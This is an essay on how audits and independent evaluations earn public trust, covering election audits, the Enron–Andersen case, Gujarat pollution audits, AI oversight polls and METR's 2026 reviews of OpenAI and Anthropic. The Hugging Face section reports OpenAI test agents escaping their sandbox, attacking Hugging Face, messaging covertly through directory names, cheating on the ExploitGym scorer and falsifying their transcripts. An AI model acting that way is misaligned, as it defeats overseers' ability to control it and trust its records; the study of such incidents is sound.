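Many people still did not believe the result of the 2020 presidential election. Bergeron-Boutin, Clayton and colleagues, in *Communicating with Voters to Build Trust in the U.S. Election System*, cite a 2023 survey in which only 36% of Republicans accepted Biden as the rightful winner. They also review research on whether such answers merely expressed support for Trump, and conclude that most of the disbelief appears sincere.

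The evidence may have affected the reasons people gave. Among Republicans who thought Biden's win illegitimate, the share who said they had solid evidence fell from 54% to 33%, while the share who said they had only suspicions rose from 15% to 30%. If they reported their reasons accurately, many had lost confidence in their evidence without changing their minds about the result.

Voters' confidence in a count depends much more on who won than on the quality of audits. NPR's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results* (2026) reports that 22% of Republicans were confident in the national vote count after Trump lost in 2020, more than 80% after he won in 2024, and 52% after the party's losses in the November 2026 midterms. The quality of audits did not change enough between these elections to account for such swings. Losing parties usually become less trusting, but the political scientist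 Thad Kousser told NPR that he would ideally expect a change of about 10 points in either direction, not 30.

Politicians' statements seem to widen these swings. Trump accepted the midterm results on election night but questioned their honesty in a post a few days later. In one experiment, reading Trump's earlier attacks on elections reduced his supporters' trust in them. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, who cite the experiment, judge that confidence is easier to damage than to strengthen, and that making elections more secure has only a weak direct effect on public opinion.

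Democrats' trust in the count also depends on who wins. After the 2020 election, their growing confidence contributed as much to the gap between the parties as Republicans' growing distrust did. A voter who trusts the count only when their own party wins is not judging whether it is accurate, even in years when the voter happens to be right.

Audits may still have persuaded some people, since nobody knows how many Republicans would have doubted the 2020 result without them. Few voters could have weighed the full evidence, because states released their results separately and in different formats, and nobody had put them together until Baltz and colleagues published their collection in 2025.

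Institutions accepted the 2020 result more readily than voters did. Judges rejected nearly all the lawsuits that challenged it, and every state certified its count. Local elected officials also trust elections more than voters do. *Confidence in elections among U.S. local officials* reports that 83% of them were very confident that their community had counted its votes accurately, compared with about 60% of registered voters. This may be because they know more about the process, or because they have all won an election.

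Election observers whom neither party controls may increase public confidence. In a 2016 experiment described by Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues, Americans who learned about capable and unbiased international monitors had more confidence in the presidential election. In a 2022 survey, 61% of Americans said that non-partisan observers would increase their confidence, while 43% said the same of partisan observers. Observers whom both supporters and critics of AI developers regard as neutral would be harder to find.

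### When a company pays its own auditor

Auditors of public companies have more reason to please the company they audit than election auditors usually have to please the winner. American law requires public companies to have an outside accounting firm audit their accounts, and the company pays the fee. A firm that refuses to approve the accounts may lose the client, including any consulting work for it. Defenders of this arrangement usually argue that a large auditor has a reputation to protect, because it has many clients and will lose them if investors learn that its approval is for sale.

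In 2000, the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. The following month, Andersen disclosed that its staff had destroyed many documents about Enron.

People who rely on company accounts say that an auditor's ties to the company matter to them. In an experiment published in 1999, D. Jordan Lowe, Marshall Geiger and Kurt Pany asked American loan officers about a company whose outside auditor also did its internal auditing. The officers thought the auditor least independent when its staff took on management tasks, and were more reassured when different staff did the internal and external audits.

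Share prices show how investors act on information about auditors. In 2001 American companies had to start disclosing how much they paid their auditors for work other than auditing. In *Disclosure of Fees Paid to Auditors and the Market Valuation of Earnings Surprises*, Jere Francis and Bin Ke (2006) compared how share prices responded to unexpected profits before and after the change. Once the fees were public, investors responded less to unexpected profits at companies that paid their auditors a lot for other services. There was no such difference before disclosure.

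The investors may have been wrong to discount these audits. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), Mark DeFond, Kannan Raghunandan and K.R. Subramanyam studied companies in financial distress. An auditor who doubts that such a company can survive should say so in the audit report, and a client would pay to avoid that warning. Auditors who earned large fees for other services were no less likely to give it. Disclosure changed what investors believed, but the study found no sign that the audits they discounted were worse.

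Reputation could explain the result, since an auditor may earn more by keeping investors' trust than by pleasing one client. The study measured only one kind of honesty. An auditor could issue the most visible warnings and still give in to the client on smaller points that outsiders would not notice.

### What happened to Andersen's other clients

If reputation works as its defenders say, the scandal should have hurt Andersen's other clients, because investors would have lost faith in their accounts too. Paul Chaney and Kirk Philipich tested this in *Shredded Reputation* (2002). In the three days after Andersen admitted destroying documents, the share prices of its other large clients fell by about 2% more than expected. The fall was larger for clients of its Houston office, which had audited Enron. Chaney and Philipich did not find that clients who paid Andersen more for non-audit services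 fared worse.

A later study, *The Market Reaction to Arthur Andersen's Role in the Enron Scandal* (Karen Nelson, Richard Price and Brian Rountree, 2008), argues that the fall was instead caused by other news in the same few days, which affected industries in which Andersen had many clients. Some investors probably did lose faith in Andersen's work, but we can't tell how many from a 2% drop over three days, because the drop was small and other events could have affected it.

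Companies acted as though Andersen's name had become a liability. Most of the firm's clients left within months, many after prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice in March 2002. A jury convicted the firm in June, and it stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

In *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (2004), Theodore Eisenberg and Jonathan Macey counted how often about 1,000 large companies had to correct their published accounts between 1997 and 2001. After adjusting for size, industry and region, they found no evidence that Andersen's clients had to do so more often than those of other large auditors. The measure misses errors that never came to light, but the result suggests that the market became sceptical of Andersen's audits in general and abandoned the sound ones along with the bad.

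That scepticism was reasonable at the time, because investors had just learned that Andersen's staff had destroyed evidence and could not quickly tell which of its audits were sound. Andersen lost its reputation only after Enron's shareholders had lost their money, and this also hurt clients that had done nothing wrong. A handful of organisations evaluate most frontier AI systems, so a scandal at one could discredit reports on several developers.

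Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. It barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit, made a committee of each company's independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, and created a public board to inspect auditors' work. The audited company still pays the auditor. Later improvements in accounting are weak evidence that any one of these reforms worked, because the act made many changes at once and the scandal had also frightened auditors.

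### Changing who pays: pollution audits in Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan had stronger evidence because they could randomly change how auditors were paid, as they report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required factories with high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who sent the readings to the state's pollution regulator.

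The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories for two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made several changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could not choose a lenient one.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' readings, usually called back-checks.
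- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Independent teams also measured emissions at factories in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but the independent teams found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit, as would be expected if auditors were choosing numbers that would pass.

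Auditors under the new system, in which the factory no longer controlled their pay, were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully for the factories under the new one, so the reform did more than replace dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Emissions also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with the old system, mostly because the worst polluters cut back. The average effect was modest, but auditors could reduce emissions only indirectly. Factory owners had to decide that an honest bad report would cost them more than cleaning up.

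The particulate figures show how much more a reader should trust the new reports. Of 100 factories, 41 met the limit and 59 did not. If the 7 that auditors reported were all over the limit, the other 52 violators passed along with the 41 factories that complied. A passing report should then have raised a reader's confidence that a factory met the limit from 41% to only 44%. If the new system cut false passes by the same 80%, only about 10 violators would pass, and a reader could be 80% confident that a factory with a passing report met the limit, even if emissions did not change.

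The experiment can't show which change caused the results, because the factories in the new system received all the changes together. With random assignment but no back-checks, auditors might have been lazy instead of biased. Back-checks alone might have failed if factories could still dismiss any auditor who told the truth. Central payment also needs someone to run the fund honestly, and a regulator that wanted to protect local industry could corrupt it.

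The back-checks worked because the engineers could measure the same chimney soon after the auditor, and both sides agreed on what a correct reading was. A second team of AI evaluators could repeat some tests in this way if the developer gave it the same version of the model. Tests of whether a model would try to escape human control cannot yet be checked like this because they still lack a settled method.

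The experiment persuaded Gujarat's regulator to adopt random assignment of auditors in 2015. The regulator had helped run the experiment and had seen the false readings beside the true ones, so it had unusually good reason to believe that the new system was better. The researchers did not test whether people living near the factories trusted the new reports more than the old ones. A resident who saw only that more factories were failing their audits might have concluded that pollution was getting worse.

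## Surveys and experiments about checks on AI

Most Americans want someone other than the developers to check powerful AI systems. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, 89% supported independent, third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 89% wanted companies to publish their safety test results.

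Few people trust AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of these companies, and another 29% answered "not so much". Since 86% wanted independent standards, at least 60% must have both wanted them and had little or no trust in the people who would have to meet them (86 + 74 − 100 = 60). In the Verasight poll, only 9% thought the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies.

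Support may be weaker for a rule that would delay a particular product. In *AI Governance*, a spring 2026 survey by the non-profit Fathom, respondents had to choose between things they wanted. On child safety, they split between requiring companies to verify a product before launch and letting companies release it sooner with continued monitoring.

### Whom people would trust with powerful AI

*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults from March and April 2025. When asked how important it was that a responsible body monitor and oversee the most capable AI systems, 78% gave a score of at least 6 out of 10 and 48% gave a 10. Respondents then chose whom they would trust most "to manage and operate" such systems, from six options and "none of the above".

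"None of the above" was the most popular answer. Among people who chose one of the six options, more than half picked one of the two kinds of partnership. The last column of the table shows how the odds of choosing each option over "none of the above" changed with each extra point of importance a respondent gave to oversight.

| Option | Support | Change in odds per point |
|---|---|---|
| Multinational partnership | Among the two highest | × 1.23 |
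| Public-private partnership | Among the two highest | No clear change |
| U.S. government | Moderate | × 1.12 |
| Private firms | Moderate | × 0.91 |
| Foreign government | Apparently low | × 0.69 |
| No oversight necessary | Apparently low | × 0.73 |

Someone who rated oversight a 10 had nearly three times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership as an otherwise similar person who rated it a 5. But Fathom found that support for international coordination on advanced AI dropped sharply when respondents were told that the United States would give up some control.

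Sargent and his colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it is also the natural answer for someone who distrusts all six options. The question was also about who should run powerful AI, not who should check it. A person might want a multinational partnership to operate the systems and a university laboratory to test them, but the list included no independent evaluator. Fathom did offer that kind of answer, and its respondents trusted independent experts and non-profits more than technology companies, federal agencies or elected officials to ensure that AI has guardrails.

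Distrust of companies does not reliably lead to trust in governments. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment in December 2025 in which 14,239 people in seven countries chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety ahead of innovation than one that did the reverse. They preferred government authority to self-regulation by technology firms by only about 3 points. Americans, Britons, Germans and Chinese respondents favoured government, Brazilians slightly favoured the firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. When the proposals concerned AI in the workplace, the preference for government disappeared.

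### Who should do the checking, and who should hear the answer

One survey experiment, with 3,002 participants, asked directly about AI audits. It used a conjoint design and gave participants information about audits. Participants rewarded firms for having their AI audited, but they valued a company's audit of itself less than an external one. This makes sense, since a company's own staff have more reason to report good news. However, people can give a firm credit for hiring an auditor without believing the auditor's conclusions.

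Another experiment, with 978 participants on a Chinese survey platform, examined accountability for a welfare benefits decision that an AI system had helped to make. The researchers varied who had to explain the decision (the AI system, its developers or the officials who operated it) and who received the explanation and could pass judgement (political leaders, experts or citizens). Participants found it more legitimate for people than for the AI system to answer for the decision, and preferred the officials to the developers.

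Participants also considered citizens more legitimate judges than politicians or experts. The researchers had predicted that experts would rank above citizens because the technology is hard to understand. If the preference holds for frontier AI, a confidential report that only specialists and regulators can read may seem less legitimate than one the public can read, even if the specialists are better at finding its mistakes. But participants could have thought that citizens ought to judge and still expected experts to be right more often.

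### Do certification labels make people trust AI?

A simpler way to communicate an audit is to put a certification label on the product. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) tested this approach in interviews with 12 people and a survey of 302 others. Labels increased trust and willingness to use AI, especially for high-stakes decisions.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three follow-up experiments. In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to screen applications. Some saw a label certifying the system as trustworthy. In the second experiment, one version of the label also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The third experiment used the longer label and added invented systems for university admissions, music and television. The table shows how much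 each label raised average ratings on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Label | Trust in the system's competence | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 128 | Simple | +0.95 | +1.10 |
| Second | 232 | Simple | +2.06 | +2.21 |
| Second | 232 | With principles | +2.63 | +2.46 |
| Third | 846 | With principles | +0.77 | +0.55 |

The same simple label had twice as large an effect in the second experiment as in the first, which suggests that the effect depends heavily on who takes part. The first two samples came from social media and direct messages, and most participants were young and lived in Germany. The third was designed to represent the British population, so its smaller effects are the better guide. It showed no sign that the label mattered more when the stakes were higher, contrary to the earlier survey.

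Participants in the third experiment read that an unnamed foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system. The system and its certificate were both fictional, yet the label raised trust by about three quarters of a point. A forger who invented a foundation and a logo might get a similar benefit.

Some of the gap may reflect distrust of systems without a label. All participants in the third experiment had read that some AI systems are certified, and the control group read that theirs was not. After seeing a certified system, people also trusted an uncertified one less. This distrust would put pressure on a developer that went without an audit, which is reasonable if the developer has something to hide but unfair if it is a small company that could not afford one.

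### Labels that made no difference

Other experiments found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, although trust rose among those who trusted the institution that issued the seal. A seal may therefore have little effect when people don't know or don't like its issuer. Participants most wanted verification, although seals for verification were the ones they understood least.

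Formal verification, the strongest kind of verification in computer science, is a mathematical proof that a system has some property for every possible input. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a proof impresses customers. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it to let an adviser invest. One group had an AI adviser with no assurance of quality, a second had one certified by TÜV, a well-known German testing body, and a third had one with a mathematical proof that it followed clients' preferences. A fourth group had a certified human adviser.

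| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| AI, mathematically verified | 3.04 | €56,020 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 |

The differences in trust and investment among the three AI advisers were not statistically significant. A useful effect on behaviour is still possible because answers varied widely. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from a proof lowering the average investment by about €3,000 to raising it by nearly €12,000. Participants in the certified group had also read that certification does not ensure that the adviser works correctly, which gave them some reason to discount it.

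People rated their understanding of how the verified adviser worked at 3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95 for the adviser without any assurance, although they had learned little about how the verified one chose investments. An AI developer could create the same feeling of understanding by mentioning a proof that covers only a minor property of its system.

Participants later learned that the adviser had either gained 10% a year for five years or lost 3% a year. This affected their trust much more than certificates or proofs had. Their reaction made some sense, since the proof showed that the adviser would respect a client's appetite for risk, not that it would make money. But the market also affects returns, so a single good or bad result is weak evidence about an adviser. Judging by results also works poorly for the worst AI risks, because the first clear result could be a disaster.

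According to OwnYourAI's summary of research on certified systems, people lose more trust when a certified system performs unreliably than when an uncertified one does, because the certificate had raised their expectations. If an evaluator approves a flawed model, people might therefore trust its developer less than if nobody had evaluated the model.

A common explanation for the mixed results is that labels work only when trust is within a certain range. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes this as a tipping point, with labels helping most when a system seems moderately trustworthy and less at either extreme. If so, a label would do little for a company that people strongly distrust. But differences between the experiments could explain the results just as well. Tausch's participants, for example, each saw one adviser, and nobody told the control group that a certificate was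 missing.

### When opinions change more than decisions

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines that described AI in cars with one of those two words. Describing the AI as trustworthy rather than reliable made it seem more benevolent and easier to use but did not significantly change judgements about specific situations.

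Warnings show a similar pattern. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people on a sycophantic AI system, one that tended to flatter users and agree with them. A label disclosing the sycophancy lowered ratings of the system's moral trustworthiness by 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. The second effect was below 0.15, the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would interest them. The labels did little to change how much the system's advice swayed people.

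Mock jurors likewise rated better evidence more highly without changing their verdicts.

### Wanting a check and believing its result

None of these polls showed respondents a favourable audit from a named evaluator and asked whether they believed it. The 86% and the 89% therefore do not measure the share of people who would accept an audit's findings. People may want audits for the same reason they would doubt a good result.

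People who think a company's system is probably unsafe, and that the company may have bought its auditor, have good reason to support mandatory audits. But as in the earlier worked example, a favourable report would raise their suspicion of the auditor more than their confidence in the system. Many of the people who both want independent standards and distrust AI executives could react this way. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation, so the strongest supporters of checks may often be the hardest to reassure.

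Verasight came closest to asking about belief when it asked whether people trusted the U.S. government or Anthropic more to determine whether a particular Anthropic model was safe. Thirty per cent chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they did not know enough about the situation. At least 45% of respondents must have supported independent review while having no opinion on whom to trust in this case. The survey did not offer an independent evaluator as a choice or show respondents any test results.

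Public support for AI evaluations could also fall when people see what the evaluations involve. Support for risk-limiting election audits fell once voters learned how few ballots the auditors would check.

The label experiments measured trust after people saw a favourable verdict, but a label, unlike a report, gives no failure rate or method that a reader could question. These experiments also compared a label only with no label, so they cannot show whether people can tell a deserved label from an undeserved one. An experiment with a simulated market for AI products came closer to testing this. Researchers varied how many of the systems were of low quality and how much sellers had to disclose, then compared people's choices with those of a perfect Bayesian reasoner. Missing information harmed adoption, and even partial disclosure could help people make better decisions. However, the disclosures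 in that market were true, whereas readers of a safety report have to consider that someone may have bought or forged it.

### The missing experiment

A suitable experiment would show each participant a two-page report on an invented developer that claims its monitoring catches AI agents trying to disable their logs. The researchers would randomly vary five features, much as Jaffe and colleagues varied the features of election audits.

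| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Result | The monitoring caught 98% of attempts, or 60% |
| Method | The evaluator designed the attempts, or the developer supplied ones it had already trained the monitor to catch |
| Evaluator | The developer's own staff, a non-profit, or a government institute |
| Funding | The developer pays for the evaluation, or a central fund does |
| Claim of forgery | None, a false one, or a true one |

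To measure discernment, the researchers need both sound and unsound reports. The unsound ones would be the report based on developer-supplied attempts and the report correctly called a forgery. For the forgery, the researchers would alter the catch rate, which participants could discover by opening a copy of the report on the evaluator's website. The researchers could then record who opened it. The forgery claim should come from the developer when the result is bad and from a critic when it is good, because earlier experiments mainly tested politicians denying damaging evidence about themselves.

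Participants would estimate the probability that the developer's claim is true, before and after reading the evaluator's report. They would also estimate how likely the evaluator is to be honest. Someone who moves from 50% to 65% after reading a favourable report has effectively given the report a likelihood ratio of about 1.9.

The researchers could test whether 1.9 is too low by telling some participants the evaluator's error rates and the share of reports that are fraudulent. With the figures from the earlier example and one fraudulent report in ten, a favourable report should raise an undecided reader's confidence to 83%. A reader whose confidence rose only to 65% would be responding as if nearly half of the reports were fraudulent.

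Such an experiment is affordable. If answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 25, about 800 participants would be enough to detect a five-point difference between two versions of one feature. The experiment would need about four times as many to test whether a false claim of forgery reduces belief in sound reports five points more than in unsound ones. Including the true claims of forgery would bring the total to about 4,700, a third as many as Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed.

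Participants should also have money at stake, because people's ratings can differ from their decisions. The researchers could give each person a few dollars to bet on whether the monitoring would pass a further test, then pay out according to whether the researchers had written that developer's claim to be true or false. Some participants should answer again a week later, when the effects of many warnings and fact-checks would have faded. The same materials would work with insurance underwriters and legislators' staff, who would be harder to recruit in large numbers but whose jobs include deciding how to act on such reports.

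## How AI safety reports were received in 2026

No one has run such an experiment yet, so the closest evidence is how people reacted to real safety reports. Several of the most widely discussed reports in 2026 came from METR, which investigated an incident at OpenAI and reviewed Anthropic's claims about its own models.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page account of the incident, and METR and the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

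The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each one must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. This is impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed that they shared a software store with other agents, and began leaving messages in its directory names. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

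The agents also falsified records. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts (the logs of their reasoning and actions) and fail any agent that had cheated, so they looked for ways to alter them. About 7% of the transcripts that investigators examined showed, at some point, a different command from the one the agent had run. These were small trials and easy to spot, and the scorer did not read transcripts anyway. Still, the systems under investigation had tampered with the evidence about themselves, whereas most discussion of fabricated evidence assumes a human forger.

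The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data and assured them that the roughly 1,300 transcripts it supplied were unredacted. It also limited the investigation, which did not cover the company's repairs or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure. The investigators did not see OpenAI's account before publication and did not check it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and let them quote the agents' raw reasoning only thirty times. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings in other parts of the inquiry, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

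The weakest part of the investigation was the analysis. Three people could not read all the material in six days, so they gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. The analysis agents made errors that took the investigators some time to notice, and they tended to accept the attacking agents' own view of what they were doing. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule it out. They disclosed all of this themselves and said the work would have been impossible in six days without AI.

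### METR's ties and OpenAI's terms

The critics whose views Curi reported attacked the investigators' connections rather than this method. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at the companies are well qualified to evaluate models.

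Critics also objected to some evaluators' links with effective altruism. An investigator from a movement that worries about AI catastrophes would be expected to exaggerate what OpenAI's agents did, whereas one too close to the company would be expected to play it down. A reader who suspects both biases has good reason to be less certain about the report, but no reason to think it errs in a particular direction.

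*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes the fullest case against METR's independence. The case rests partly on METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would have to step aside. Gyges also points out that METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models. METR used about $400,000 worth of free use in the Hugging Face investigation.

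METR spent those credits on the investigation, and Gyges accepts that it would never resell them, so they are not much like a fee. But they give a company some leverage, because METR could not have analysed the transcripts without them. Gyges's argument about indirect funding is weaker. Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are investors in Anthropic, had given money to RAND, a research organisation, and a programme there recently gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR all along, but admits having no proof.

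METR's reply about funding is therefore a good answer to the charge that developers pay it, but not to the charge that its staff may go easy on friends. The investigators acknowledged that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this had affected how they drafted and edited the report, but they stood by their conclusions.

The investigators' findings were unflattering to OpenAI. In the earlier theoretical example, an unfavorable report proved that the auditor had not been bought. That argument is weaker here because OpenAI had already admitted the attack, so even a compliant investigator would have had to confirm it.

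Some readers blamed OpenAI instead. On the web forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* criticized only OpenAI, for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. A reader can share this objection without distrusting METR, since even an honest investigator can report only what the company lets them see and publish.

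### Agreeing for different reasons

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The company also disclosed that a gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other disclosures, including a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

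In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe and pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm misalignment could cause.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

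Two readers can agree that a risk is low for different reasons, and those reasons affect how much their estimates rise for a more capable model. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing one, a tendency to do so, and a failure of the safeguards, and both readers treat these as independent. The first reader gives each a 10% chance, so the risk is 0.1%. The second agrees about capability but gives the other two a 50% chance each, so the risk is 2.5%. Both might call the risk low. If the next model is 90% likely to be capable enough, the first reader's estimate rises to 0.9% and the second's to 22.5%. METR's agreement with Anthropic in October is therefore little reassurance about later, more capable models.

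A heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) said that METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. A short summary can easily leave out one of these findings, and a supporter or critic of Anthropic could quote either one accurately and still mislead people about the review.

Readers also had reason to worry about the terms of the review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

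A veto does little harm if everyone knows that a review is under way. Even if the company suppresses every unfavourable review, readers can treat silence as bad news, and with the error rates used earlier, a favourable review is still nine times as likely if the system is safe as if it is not. But a company could mislead readers by commissioning reviews in secret. If it asked three independent reviewers and published only one favourable result, it would have one to publish 99.9% of the time if the system were safe and 27% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio would fall from 9 to 3.7, so an undecided reader should be 79% confident that the system is safe instead of 90%.

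Anthropic removed nothing from the review, but it had removed some material from the public version of its own report. METR saw examples in the internal version that led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Other readers could not examine these examples and had to rely on METR's account. A reader who thinks METR is too friendly to Anthropic has little reason to doubt this finding, since it counts against the company, but one who thinks METR exaggerates the dangers of AI has no way to check it.

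### More access for METR, less evidence for readers

METR's next assessment of Anthropic was much more thorough, but readers could see less of the evidence behind it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

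METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relied on an index of test scores that had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests than its competitors do.

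METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and had kept the right to say whether redactions affected its findings. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

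Anthropic's reason is plausible, since information about how a company speeds up AI research would be valuable to its competitors, and faster progress everywhere might be dangerous. But a company could give the same reason for hiding embarrassing evidence. Readers can't tell which is the case without seeing the material, so they have to rely on METR's description of it.

METR's access revealed something that outsiders could not have found. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in its private report and called it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".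 Brinsa correctly complains that the public received METR's verdict without the evidence, but without METR the public would have had only Anthropic's more reassuring wording.

In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

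### A standard for independence

When readers can't see the evidence, they need some assurance that the evaluator is honest. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has tried to provide this with AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and the evaluator must disclose relevant conflicts of interest. The standard includes a checklist that evaluators can publish with their reports. This is an improvement, since few of the evaluation reports that Staufer and colleagues scored described the evaluators' background at all.

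In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard has serious loopholes. Evaluators answer a checklist question about whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor at the time. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who has an offer to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past too. *PNAS* considers competing interests from the 48 months before submission.

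One of METR's evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic while METR was assessing the company, yet METR answered no to the question about simultaneous employment. The *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, also credited a METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI, and its checklist does not mention the researcher's earlier job.

Bak-Coleman next raises concerns about competitors. AEF-1 bars the developer from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly forbid control by a rival. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its outside assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still owns a stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not disqualify Goodfire for it. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for writing clinical guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing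 product can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

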